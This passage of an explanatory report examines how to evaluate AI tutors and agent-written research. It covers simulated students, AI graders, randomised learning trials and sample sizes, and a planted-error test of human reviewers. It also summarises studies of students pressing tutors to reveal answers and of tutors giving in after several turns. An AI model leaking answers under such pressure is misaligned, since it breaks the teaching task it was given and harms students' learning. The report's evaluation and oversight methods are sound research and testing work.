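Turns in a real conversation aren't independent. If a tutor misdiagnoses a student at turn three, its next several replies may build on the mistake. Failures are also far more common with some students and topics than with others. If 1% is the true average over all turns, this clustering makes the 26% estimate too high. For example, if all failures occur in one-tenth of conversations, at a rate of 10% per turn, only 9.6% of all conversations contain a failure. But students in that tenth encounter an average of three failures each, and they may well be the ones who were already struggling.

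The 26% can also be too low, most likely when the 1% comes from short tests with cooperative students. If the risk is 1% per turn for the first ten turns and 3% per turn for the next twenty, as the student gets tired and starts asking for answers, about 51% of conversations contain a failure. The calculation is a good reason to worry about long conversations, but an assessor should still run conversations as long as real ones and count how many contain a failure.

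### Teaching quality and safety in ELBench

SafeTutors tests for failures under pressure. *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also measures how well models do ordinary teaching tasks, such as explaining a concept, planning a lesson and guiding a student through a problem. It tests nine newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, on general ability, safety, practical teaching and educational judgment.

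The top six models' overall scores were too close to rank them, but different models led on different parts. Models that scored higher on safety tended to score lower on practical teaching, with a correlation of −0.83. "Safety" here mostly means refusing or redirecting harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. In SafeTutors, however, even a polite, accurate solution can be unsafe, so a tutor could pass one safety test and fail the other.

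The correlation doesn't prove that making a tutor safer makes it teach worse, because it comes from nine models and the practical teaching score rests on only 45 tasks. The Chinese models led on safety, especially on content that is sensitive specifically in China, so the result may partly reflect where the companies are based. ELBench is more useful as a warning against relying on a single overall score. It also gives schools a reason to question the label "made for education", because neither of the two specialised models came first in either part that tested teaching.

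### Simulated students

ELBench's tutoring task uses a simulated student, as many tests do. An LLM receives a description of a student, which may include an age and a misconception, and plays that student in a chat with the tutor. Testers can run thousands of these conversations overnight, including ones that would be wrong to try on a child.

Simulated students are often too easy to teach. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the student's next message in real online conversations between maths tutors and middle-school students. When the real student made an error, models given ordinary instructions made the same error at most about 3% of the time. A score near 100% would be unrealistic, because even another real student would often make a different error. But the models also gave too many correct answers and wrote too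 much. Real students averaged about four words per message, while one simulated student averaged eleven. Models trained on real conversations behaved more like real students but still rarely predicted the right error.

According to *StudentSim* (2026), teachers in earlier research found simulated students too attentive, too fluent and emotionally flat. But in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning based AI tutor for Socratic Interdisciplinary Instruction* (2025), experts comparing replies in a blind test chose the simulated student's 41.7% of the time and the real student's 42.1%. Even so, a simulated student can write realistic messages without learning, or failing to learn, as a real one would.

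Lee and colleagues encountered this problem when they gave tutors either the simulated student's actual misconception or a wrong one. After tutoring, the student solved a new problem 76.6% of the time when the tutor had the right diagnosis and 80.8% when it had the wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, or the student may have recovered regardless of what the tutors said. Either way, the test couldn't distinguish good diagnosis from bad, so it would probably have missed the failure in the bracket example.

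Simulated students are also poor at pressing a tutor for the answer. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) found that those told to do so often cooperated or solved the problem themselves, and that the tutors which gave in took about five to ten turns on average. A five-turn test with a polite simulated student would miss many of these failures. Teachers should write some of the persistent requests themselves, or take them from real conversations that students have agreed to share.

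### AI graders

An AI grader is a model that reads a conversation and scores it against written criteria. Researchers usually check graders with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *L2-Bench* (2026), which covers language teaching, the kappa between the AI grader and teaching practitioners was 0.75. Jiang and colleagues chose a grader whose average kappa with experts was 0.83.

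The AI graders agreed well with people in Lee and colleagues' study. Their kappa with a majority vote of three people ranged from 0.74 to 0.91, while the three people's kappa with one another was only 0.51 to 0.55. A majority vote is easier to match because it smooths out individual disagreements, so the higher kappa doesn't mean that the AI judged better than people. The three people had a background in mathematics but weren't necessarily teachers.

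The grading criteria can matter more than the choice of grader. Lee and colleagues scored the same 2,250 conversations with a rule that looked for the exact answer and with an AI grader that also accepted paraphrases and sound reasoning. The success rate was 42.1% under the rule and 81.3% under the AI grader. Human ratings of a sample were much closer to the AI grader's, so the exact rule was too harsh. Even so, readers can't interpret a supplier's claim of "81% success" unless the supplier explains what counted as success.

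AI graders judge some qualities of a reply better than others. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) compared AI ratings of replies with ratings from eight people who had tutored maths. The correlation was 0.79 for how caring a reply was and 0.54 for how useful it was. An AI grader may therefore misjudge a warm reply that doesn't help.

A grader also has only the transcript, so it can't tell whether a student who typed "ok got it" understood. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) found that only 10 of 88 studies directly measured human learning, and transcripts can't replace that measurement. The paper also warns that when a simulated student and a grader share the same preferences, the student may respond best to whatever the grader likes. As with audit agents, using models from different companies helps only partly.

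### A test a school can run

A school or its supplier can combine these methods in seven steps.

1. Sample tasks from the actual curriculum, and add a few from topics the class hasn't reached, because students will ask about those too.
2. For each topic, have teachers write several wrong answers that result from common misconceptions. Include correct answers reached by unusual methods, or a tutor that always finds fault will score well.
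3. Ask for the solution repeatedly, both at the start and after 10 or 20 turns.
4. Present the same mistake as different students would, varying age, fluency in English and disability. A reply that refers to "the red line" is no use to a blind student, and a long paragraph may defeat a student with dyslexia.
5. Add messages about danger, distress and loneliness, and check that any alert reaches the named person.
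6. Run each conversation several times, because the tutor may reply differently each time, and let some run as long as a real session.
7. Have an AI grader score everything and teachers grade a sample.

The fourth step compares results by group because a tutor can do well on average and still fail one group of students. *EduWild* calls for this kind of check across language backgrounds, accessibility needs and levels of knowledge before wider use. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for comparing how tutors treat students from different demographic groups.

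Teachers need precise questions to grade tutoring conversations consistently. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) asks whether the tutor noticed the mistake, located it correctly, revealed the answer, gave correct guidance and made the next step clear. *EduFair-Bench* adds a useful rule: asking a student to go through the steps again doesn't count as noticing a mistake. The tutor has to respond to the error itself. Two teachers should grade some of the same conversations, since their disagreements will show which questions are unclear.

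The teachers' sample should include replies that the AI grader passed. Suppose a test produces 5,000 replies and the grader flags 300. Teachers read all 300 and confirm 240 failures. They also read a random 200 of the other 4,700 and find four failures, or 2%. At that rate, the grader missed about 94 failures in total and caught roughly 72% of them all. Because this estimate is based on only four failures, the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 240. A larger sample would narrow the range.

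The school should set a separate limit for each kind of failure before it sees the results, because an average would let hundreds of clear explanations cancel out one dangerous reply to a child in distress. The number of conversations it needs without a failure depends on the claim it wants to support.

The school should repeat the test after every change to the model or its instructions, because a change that improves one behavior can make another worse. Shapiro and Lindemann (2026), in *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education*, tested a new model for a university tutor. The new model handled some corrections better but introduced new factual errors and lost track of some conversations, so they kept the old one.

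*EduWild* reports a similar trade-off. Extra instructions aimed at six common failures cut them from an average of 1.41 to 0.49 per conversation, but the share of conversations in which the chatbot gave the answer too early rose from 6.0% to 9.8%. With only 100 conversations in each group, that rise could be due to chance, but a retest that covered only the six targeted failures would have missed it.

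## Measuring what students learn when the agent is taken away

To measure what students learn from an AI tutor, researchers give it to some students and not to others, then test everyone without AI. Transcripts of the tutoring sessions don't show whether a student can expand a bracket a week later without help.

### What a convincing trial needs

Random assignment matters most, because students who choose to use a tutor differ from those who don't, and may be keener or further behind. Randomly assigned groups start out alike on average, so a later difference in scores probably comes from the tutor. Researchers should compare everyone assigned to the tutor with everyone assigned to the alternative, including students who never logged in. This intention-to-treat analysis measures what a school gains by offering the tutor.

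Students without the agent need a fair alternative, usually studying the same topic for the same time with the materials they would otherwise have used. If they do nothing, the trial can show only that an hour of study is better than none. Everyone should take an unaided test straight after the lesson and another some weeks later to check what they remember. Conversation logs show which students asked the agent for explanations rather than answers. Suppliers will need similar logs wherever rules require them to monitor cognitive offloading.

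Few studies have all of this. By November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University had found 52 studies with strong evidence of cause and effect in a collection of 1,686 papers. In March, they had found 20 in a smaller collection.

Researchers usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. A gain of 0.2 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. That is a respectable result compared with the median of 0.10 SD that Contractor and Reyes (2026) cite in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* for 747 randomised trials of all kinds of teaching programmes.

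### Asking for answers or for help

In the best-known trial, at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 maths students one of two versions of GPT-4 or no AI (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher taught a topic, and students practised it and then took an exam on similar problems without laptops, books or notes (Dolan, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, 2026).

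During practice, one group had only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but also had the correct solutions and hidden, teacher-designed instructions to give hints instead of answers.

During practice, the GPT Base group scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor group scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as the textbook group, so the guardrails removed most of the harm. The tutor more than doubled practice scores but produced no measurable gain in learning, so a supplier that reported only the practice scores would have greatly overstated its benefit.

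Student surveys would not have revealed the problem either. According to Dolan, the GPT Base group felt they had learned as much as the others.

Most students with GPT Base just asked for the answer, and its answers were right only 51% of the time. They may have done badly because they skipped the work or because they copied wrong answers. GPT Tutor fixed both problems, so the trial can't show which one mattered more.

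*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two explanations, because the assistant, GPT-5, was given the correct answer to every problem. The researchers recruited American adults online to solve 15 fraction problems, and removed the assistant without warning before the last three. People who had been given the assistant solved 57% of those three problems, against 74% for people who had worked alone. They also skipped more of them, 20% against 11%. There was no penalty for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as giving up.

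Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this experiment. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, which probably left more weak participants in the AI group. In a second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, they screened everyone with a pretest without AI. The gap narrowed to 71% against 77%, or 0.20 SD, and the difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could easily be due to chance. Getting correct answers from the assistant still seems to harm later unaided work a little. The evidence about persistence is weaker than the paper's title suggests, although they report the same pattern in a third experiment, on reading.

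In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and this subgroup solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% in the group without AI. This doesn't show that hints are harmless, because people chose how to use the assistant. Those who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%, far more than the group without AI, although neither had any help. The non-users were probably better at fractions or more determined from the start, and the same may be true of some who asked for hints.

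Contractor and Reyes found a benefit from an ordinary chatbot. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. About half could use AI, and nearly all who did used ChatGPT with GPT-4o. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, the group with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher, or 0.28 SD. On a second unaided test a week later, which was unannounced, they were still 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 SD. Graders also rated their unaided essays 0.24 SD higher.

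Both one-week gains fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. On the immediate test, students with AI access broke the rules more often, and the gain falls to 0.15 SD without the students who admitted doing so. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later.

In the chat logs, 61% of the students who used AI worked with it as a tutor, 9% had it do the work, and 27% did both. Students who had AI do the work submitted essays that graders rated 1.5 SD above those of students without access. A week later, writing without AI, they scored slightly below the group without access. Those who had used AI as a tutor were still 0.24 SD ahead on the test. This fits the idea that how students use AI matters more than whether they have access to it, but the 9% were only six or seven students, and students chose for themselves how to use it.

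Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers decide how students use the same tool. Contractor and Reyes found six in which researchers steered some students towards using AI as a tutor, for example with a prompt that withholds answers or an instruction to take notes. In four, this raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the fifth, students who used a tutor with built-in support learned no more than those who used ChatGPT. In the sixth, written guidance led students to paste questions less often but did not raise their exam scores.

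In a trial by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 gave 199 American college students feedback on their work. Those who received the answer and an explanation at once did better on a later test than those who received encouragement and hints first. Walker and colleagues point out that the AI generated the guidance in this trial, while teachers supplied it in the Turkish one. Bad hints may waste time that students could have spent on a good explanation, so a supplier's statement that its tutor gives hints first is only weak evidence that students will learn.

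### Compared with what?

*Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (Harvard Gazette, 2024) reports on a trial in autumn 2023, in which Harvard physicists led by Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller compared an AI tutor with their own teaching. Half of 194 students took one lesson in class while the other half took it at home with the tutor, and the next week they swapped. The average score after the lesson was 4.4 with the tutor and 3.6 in class. The gain from students' starting scores was about twice as large with the tutor.

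The class was a strong comparison because its teachers had refined it for years and students spent much of it solving problems together. The tutor also differed greatly from an ordinary chatbot. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* explains that it had the correct solutions, revealed them one step at a time, and encouraged students to try first. Staff supervised the home sessions over Zoom.

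But the students with the tutor also worked alone and at their own pace, which may explain some of the gain. A well-designed self-paced lesson without AI might have done nearly as well. The tests also came straight after each lesson, so they didn't measure what students remembered later. Kestin thinks the tutor is suited to introducing new topics before class. That conflicts with Li's advice to keep chatbots away from students who are first learning a concept, but Li studied a chatbot with planted errors, whereas Kestin's tutor had an answer key.

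Other trials compare AI with human tutors. In the LearnLM trial in UK schools, 165 students aged 13 to 15 received maths tutoring over seven weeks. Walker and colleagues report that students with the AI did at least as well as those with human tutors alone, and better on new topics. Human tutors checked every message, so the result supports supervised AI tutoring but is not evidence about the same model tutoring a child at home unsupervised.

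*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tutors without that supervision. That summer, 2,383 adults, mostly students, prepared for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. They took a practice test, spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors or a human tutor, and then took an unaided test with new questions. Others watched unrelated videos instead of working with a tutor. The AI group's scores rose 6.15 percentage points more than the video group's, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27.

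The average gain with AI tutors was 0.58 points smaller than with human tutors, with a plausible range from 2.18 points smaller to 1.03 points larger. Northcutt and colleagues call the two equivalent because that whole range lies within 4.09 points of zero. This limit is generous, since it is two-thirds of the benefit over watching videos. The pooled result is still good, because even the bottom of its range would preserve most of that benefit. The claim of equivalence is less secure for the verbal section, where the data did not establish it, and for individual AI tutors. One of these tutors, Gemma 4 31B, cost under seven cents a session.

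StudentBench also had no group that spent the hour on practice questions alone, so its results don't show how much of the gain depended on having a tutor. Handshake AI, the company behind the study, funded it and recruited the participants through its own platform.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) may offer schools the closest comparison to everyday life. It tested Medly, whose maker has one of the contracts in England's tutoring programme. The study randomly assigned pupils in Years 9 and 10 to revise a science topic their class had already covered, either with Medly or by any other means, including rival apps. Both groups were assigned about 30 minutes of revision a week for four weeks. Medly pupils then scored an average of 13.95 out of 35, against 11.39 for the others, a gain of 0.33 SD (plausible range 0.18 to 0.48).

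The study's main weakness is that 31% of the 929 pupils never took the final test (33% in the comparison group and 28% in the Medly group), and nobody knows how they would have scored. An AI marked the tests. Teachers checked the marks, and they would often have known which pupils had used Medly. Harrison and colleagues call the result preliminary, and the study needs repeating with fewer pupils missing the final test.

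AI tutors compare less well with some simple or existing alternatives. In a trial of 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15, included in the review by Walker and colleagues, taking notes on a text led to better understanding and recall than discussing it with a GPT-3.5 chatbot. The pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful. In the largest randomised school trial of an AI tutor in the review, Oreopoulos and colleagues added one to a maths practice platform used by 6,997 American pupils. The tutor slowed their practice and, overall, didn't improve their scores on a delayed test. An AI tutor may add little to software that already gives feedback.

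A trial with 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone had the opposite result. For eight weeks, one group used Google's Gemini in half of its maths lessons, working in pairs on objectives set by the teachers. This group gained 0.26 SD more than pupils who had standard lessons, although the stronger pupils benefited most. Teachers ran these lessons, so the result is as much evidence for a well-organised classroom programme as for the AI.

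### Study that nobody supervises

In most of these trials, researchers or teachers decided how long students worked. At home, a student can use AI to finish in ten minutes and stop. Barcaui tested something close to this with 85 Brazilian business students who prepared a presentation. According to Walker and colleagues, students with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 hours for those without. The ChatGPT group scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same 35 minutes, so their trial could not have detected harm from students spending less time on the work.

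Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary homework in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*. Their study was observational, so they didn't assign students to use AI, and they couldn't see who used it. Instead, they compared two kinds of problem in records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but a problem that requires reading and adjusting an interactive graph is much harder to give to a chatbot. A general change in the courses or students should have affected both kinds, so a gap that opens only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 suggests AI use.

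Over the next eleven quarters, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The relative drop was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds. Response times to word problems on a separate placement test also fell, but only when students were unsupervised.

The researchers then looked at placement-test questions that the software had assigned at random. Under supervision, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 70% of students would previously have answered correctly, about 64% would now, with a plausible range from 57% to just under 70%. Without supervision, the same relative odds rose by 85%.

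Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use could produce both results, but the two could have separate causes. The rise on unsupervised tests very probably comes from students using AI during the test. The fall on supervised tests could come from skipped practice, or from something else that makes word problems harder, such as weaker reading. The supervised result also rests on 6,698 answers, while the figures on study time come from 3.2 million records of different students. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The study is strong evidence that students now rush work they can paste into a chatbot, and moderate evidence that they learn less as a result.

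### Weighing the whole

The table sets out seven of the comparisons. A plus sign means that the AI group did better without AI.

| Students and subject | AI and date | Compared with | Time of last test | Unaided result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish high school, maths | GPT-4, autumn 2023 | Textbook and notes | Same session | −17% with GPT Base; about equal with GPT Tutor |
| Harvard, physics | Custom GPT tutor, autumn 2023 | Active class | Same session | About twice the gain |
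| Brazilian undergraduates, AI | ChatGPT, published 2025 | Study without AI | 45 days later | Lower |
| US undergraduates, new topics | GPT-4o, spring 2025 | Study without AI | One week later | +0.21 SD |
| US adults, fractions | GPT-5, published 2026 | Working alone | Same session | −0.20 SD |
| English pupils, science revision | Medly, published 2026 | Usual revision | After four weeks | +0.33 SD |
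| US adults, GRE | 13 AI tutors, summer 2026 | Unrelated videos | Same session | +6.15 points |

AI tends to help when it adds explanation or feedback to study that students would do anyway, and to harm learning when it replaces that study, so these results conflict less than they appear to. The Middlebury students had a fixed period to learn something new, and most used ChatGPT to explain it. The Turkish students and the adults solving fractions had exercises to complete, and most asked for the answers. Guardrails and supervision probably help because they make it harder to skip the work, but a tutor with good guardrails may still add nothing if the alternative is already good.

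*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford review from March, suggests a reason. Some difficulties during practice improve long-term memory even though they make the practice feel less effective, so an AI that removes them will seem to help at the time. The review also concluded that tools designed for teaching showed more promise than general chatbots. By November the evidence for this was less clear, because Walker and colleagues had found general chatbots that improved learning, as at Middlebury, and educational tools that did no better than a general one. They conclude that what a tool provides may matter more than its type.

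Wrong answers may have caused some of the harm in Turkey, and current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths. But the GPT-5 experiment found a loss even when every answer was correct, so more accurate models alone won't solve the problem.

The evidence is thinnest on what schools most need to know, which is whether their own students make lasting gains. Of the 52 studies, 42 concern tools for students, and only five of those took place in American schools. Most of the newer ones involve college students or other adults. A few American studies found gains that lasted up to a week, but Walker and colleagues found nothing that establishes lasting gains. On this evidence, an approver can reasonably accept a supervised tutor for revision, but the burden of proof for unsupervised homework should be on the supplier.

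### Should the test allow AI?

Some people object that unaided tests measure the wrong thing. Students will have AI at work, so testing them without it may be as artificial as testing long division without a calculator. If people produce better work with AI, what they can do without it may not matter much.

The usual reply, made by Ibrahim and colleagues, is that people need such skills to catch the AI's mistakes. Hamsa Bastani makes the same point in Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. A trial in the Stanford review offers slight support, since students who were better at prompting an AI and checking its output learned more from ChatGPT.

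Rismanchian and colleagues question the comparison with calculators. A student with a calculator still has to decide what to multiply and whether the result makes sense, while one who pastes the whole problem into an agent hands over those decisions too. They also say that calculators caused no similar loss of knowledge, but they can't test that with their data.

AI mistakes are a weaker reason to test students without the tool than they were in 2023, when GPT Base got half its answers wrong. If a tool is almost always right and always available, some skills will no longer be worth a child's time. But later lessons in a school subject depend on earlier ones. A student who can't expand a bracket will struggle to follow a lesson on quadratic equations, and won't know whether the AI has solved the problem they meant to give it. Tutoring agents are claimed to help students learn, so the main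 measure has to remain a test taken without the agent.

The objection is still a good reason to add another test. Both groups could solve problems with an AI that has a few planted errors, much like the chatbot Li and colleagues used. If the tutored students score well unaided but accept the errors, they have learned the subject but not how to use the tool. A school that cares how well students work with AI should want both results.

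### How many students a trial needs

A trial can miss a real effect simply because it is too small. The number of students each group needs is

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the smallest effect worth detecting, in SD. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For an effect of 0.2 SD, *n* is 2 × 7.85 / 0.04, or about 392 students in each group. Halving the effect to 0.1 SD quadruples the number to about 1,570.

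This works if students are randomly assigned one by one. Schools often prefer to assign whole classes, so that one teacher doesn't have to run two lessons at once. But students in the same class share a teacher and tend to have similar scores, so 25 classmates provide less information than 25 students from different schools. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity as the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With classes of *m* students and an intraclass correlation of *r*, the trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many students as one that assigns students individually.

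With classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.15, the multiplier is 1 + 24 × 0.15, or 4.6. Each group then needs about 1,805 students, or 73 classes, so the whole trial needs 146 classes. Whether a trial of 1,000 students is large enough therefore depends on whether it randomly assigned individual students or whole classes.

Several things change these numbers:

- A pretest helps because it explains part of the variation in final scores. If the two correlate at 0.7, a trial that assigns students individually needs only about half as many, roughly 200 in each group.
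- Dropout works the other way. To finish with 392 students in a group after losing 30%, researchers have to start with 560. This restores the numbers but doesn't correct the bias if weaker students are the ones who leave.
- A school may only want to show that a tutor does no harm. To rule out a loss of 0.2 SD when the true difference is zero, it again needs about 392 students in each group. A small trial that finds "no significant difference" hasn't shown this.

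A single school that splits two classes of 25 into equal groups can reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 SD or more, which is larger than almost every effect in the Stanford review. The school would detect a very large loss in learning, but would probably miss a loss like the one in the second fractions experiment.

Harrison and colleagues got round this in their Medly study by combining small trials run by individual teachers, with software handling the random assignment and analysis. Assigning pupils individually within each class avoided most of the increase in sample size that assigning whole classes requires, though pupils can share a login with a friend in the other group. Teachers can also repeat these small trials when the product changes, whereas the supplier may have replaced the model by the time the results of a 146-class trial are available. A school that can't join a small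 trial should ask the supplier for a randomised trial with pupils of the same age, the same kind of supervision and an unaided test at least several weeks later.

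## Keeping human review of agent-written research effective

A school can find out what students have learned by testing them without the agent. Laboratories need to test whether scientists still notice when an agent is wrong, because scientists will keep using agents in their work.

### Why scientists stop checking

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites evidence that language models have reversed the link between complex prose and quality, so that papers with more complex prose now tend to be weaker. Reviewers may therefore miss problems if they check a paper less carefully because it reads well. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, reports estimates that by September 2024 AI had helped to write as much as 22% of published work in computer science and about 9% in mathematics.

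Reviewers also have more to read. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. Mo calculates that the gap between what agents produce and what people can check could grow between 250-fold and 30,000-fold in five years. Mo extrapolates from the length of the tasks agents can finish, which is a poor guide to how many claims someone has to check, so only the prediction of a growing gap is credible, not its size.

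Rare, serious errors are the hardest to stay alert for, because a reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the early pages has little reason to slow down for later ones. Vivek Natarajan, who co-leads Co-Scientist, told Google DeepMind that one invented claim ten pages into an agent's output can ruin all of it.

Finally, people who stop doing a task get worse at judging it. Google DeepMind warns that agents could de-skill young scientists before they have developed the judgment to use them well, and suggests periods of agent-free work in graduate training. Trials have measured this loss of skill in students, but there is much less evidence about working scientists. Agent-free periods are still a worthwhile precaution because they are easy to arrange and a laboratory will need people who can redo an analysis by hand when they doubt the agent's version.

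### Messeri and Crockett's argument

A scientist can check every claim and still misjudge how well they understand the result. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) notes that scientists depend on what colleagues know, because nobody understands a whole field alone, and that people easily mistake other people's knowledge for their own. In one experiment it cites, participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported, without any basis, that they understood it better themselves. Other studies found the same effect in people who had just searched the internet for an explanation.

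Messeri and Crockett argue that AI tools invite this mistake because they seem objective, tireless and better than humans at handling data. They describe three illusions:

- Explanatory depth: a researcher whose model predicts something with 97% accuracy believes they know why it happens.
- Exploratory breadth: researchers believe they are testing every plausible hypothesis, when they are testing the ones that suit AI tools.
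- Objectivity: researchers believe a tool has no point of view, although it carries those of its developers and training data.

More accurate models wouldn't remove these illusions and might strengthen the first one. Messeri and Crockett don't want scientists to give up AI, and they consider the risk low for routine tasks and for work within a person's own expertise, such as code they could have written given enough time. An approver can therefore ask whether anyone on the team could have done the analysis without the agent.

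Later experiments partly support the argument. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two studies by Fernandes and colleagues in which a total of 698 participants solved logic problems like those used in American law school admissions. In the first study, help from a language model raised scores by about three points, but participants still rated themselves about four points too high. This shows that better answers don't bring better self-knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that AI causes the overconfidence, because people often overrate themselves without AI too. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice has this effect even when it is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

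Evidence from researchers is less alarming. At ICML 2026, the organisers randomly assigned some papers and reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed limited use. Reviewers' stated confidence averaged 3.57 out of 5 for papers under the ban and 3.55 for the others, yet in a later survey, 57% of the reviewers who had used a model said it had made them more confident. Many reviewers broke the rules, which would have made any real difference look smaller, and the ratings measured confidence rather than understanding. The trial therefore gives some reassurance about experts judging papers near their own field, but very little about people accepting work outside their expertise, such as a biologist relying on an agent's statistics.

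### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

The illusion of exploratory breadth would matter most if research were narrowing. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of this question, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. They took 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in six natural sciences, and used a language model to identify the 310,957 that used AI methods. Another model used each paper's title and abstract to place it on a map, with papers on similar topics close together. They measured the breadth of a batch of papers as the distance from its centre to its farthest paper.

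Batches of AI papers were 4.63% narrower than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often, which suggests that they gathered around a popular result without building on each other. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. If both patterns reflect effects of AI, scientists have a strong personal incentive to use it even though it makes science as a whole less varied.

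The comparison can't establish that AI narrows the range of topics scientists study. AI papers make up only 0.75% of the total, so a narrower range among them doesn't mean that science as a whole has narrowed. Machine learning needs large datasets, so scientists in data-rich areas adopt it more readily, and they might have studied the same topics without it. Hao and colleagues identify the availability of data as a likely reason for the concentration. AI papers also share vocabulary such as "neural network", which could place them closer together on the map even when their subjects differ. Well-funded or ambitious scientists may adopt AI sooner, which could explain some of the gap in productivity. The gap remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of their data also covers older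 methods, so it is weak evidence about today's agents.

*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) suggests the opposite in its study of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. It found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. This is better evidence of causation, because AlphaFold supplied structures for neglected proteins whether or not the researchers studying them had chosen to use AI. Early drug development hasn't yet shifted towards those proteins.

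Agents seem to propose a narrower range of research ideas than human researchers do. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas with five agent systems and five models. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same areas, and stayed much closer to the literature the agents started from than later human work did. The comparison slightly favors the human papers, because authors and reviewers had filtered them over years, while the agents' ideas were unfiltered. But the result fits the finding that models from different companies propose similar hypotheses.

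These results are compatible if the effect depends on what the AI supplies. AlphaFold gave scientists information they lacked about neglected subjects, whereas an idea-generating agent mostly recombines what people have already published. The AI's capability may also matter. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises economic models by Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI makes incremental work cheaper and therefore more attractive, and only highly capable AI pushes scientists towards novel questions. A laboratory can't settle these questions by itself, but it can have scientists write down their own hypotheses before they see the agent's list. If the two lists grow more alike each year, the agent may be narrowing what the scientists think of.

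### Planting errors to measure reliance

Scientists give flattering accounts of how carefully they check an agent's work. In the ICML survey, 84% of the reviewers who had used a language model said they had read and verified its output very or extremely carefully, but nobody observed them doing so. By contrast, Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which researchers inserted a flaw into a paper and only one of 79 human reviews identified it.

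The planted-error test for audit agents also works on a laboratory's own staff:

1. Someone who won't be reviewing changes some claims in agent-written reports that the laboratory has already verified, imitating mistakes the agent really makes, such as a dropped caveat or a citation that supports less than the text implies.
2. Give the reports to the usual reviewers, with the usual tools and deadlines. Tell them that some reports will contain planted errors, but not which ones.
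3. Record how many planted errors they accept, how many correct claims they reject, and how long they take.
4. Restore the original text before a report goes anywhere else. Never plant an error in instructions that a robot will carry out.

Both error counts are necessary because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. The table compares two hypothetical agents, each making 1,000 claims.

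| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong claims | 100 | 50 |
| Share of wrong claims that reviewers catch | 80% | 60% |
| Wrong claims accepted | 20 | 20 |
| Share of correct claims that reviewers reject | 10% | 4% |
| Correct claims rejected | 90 | 38 |
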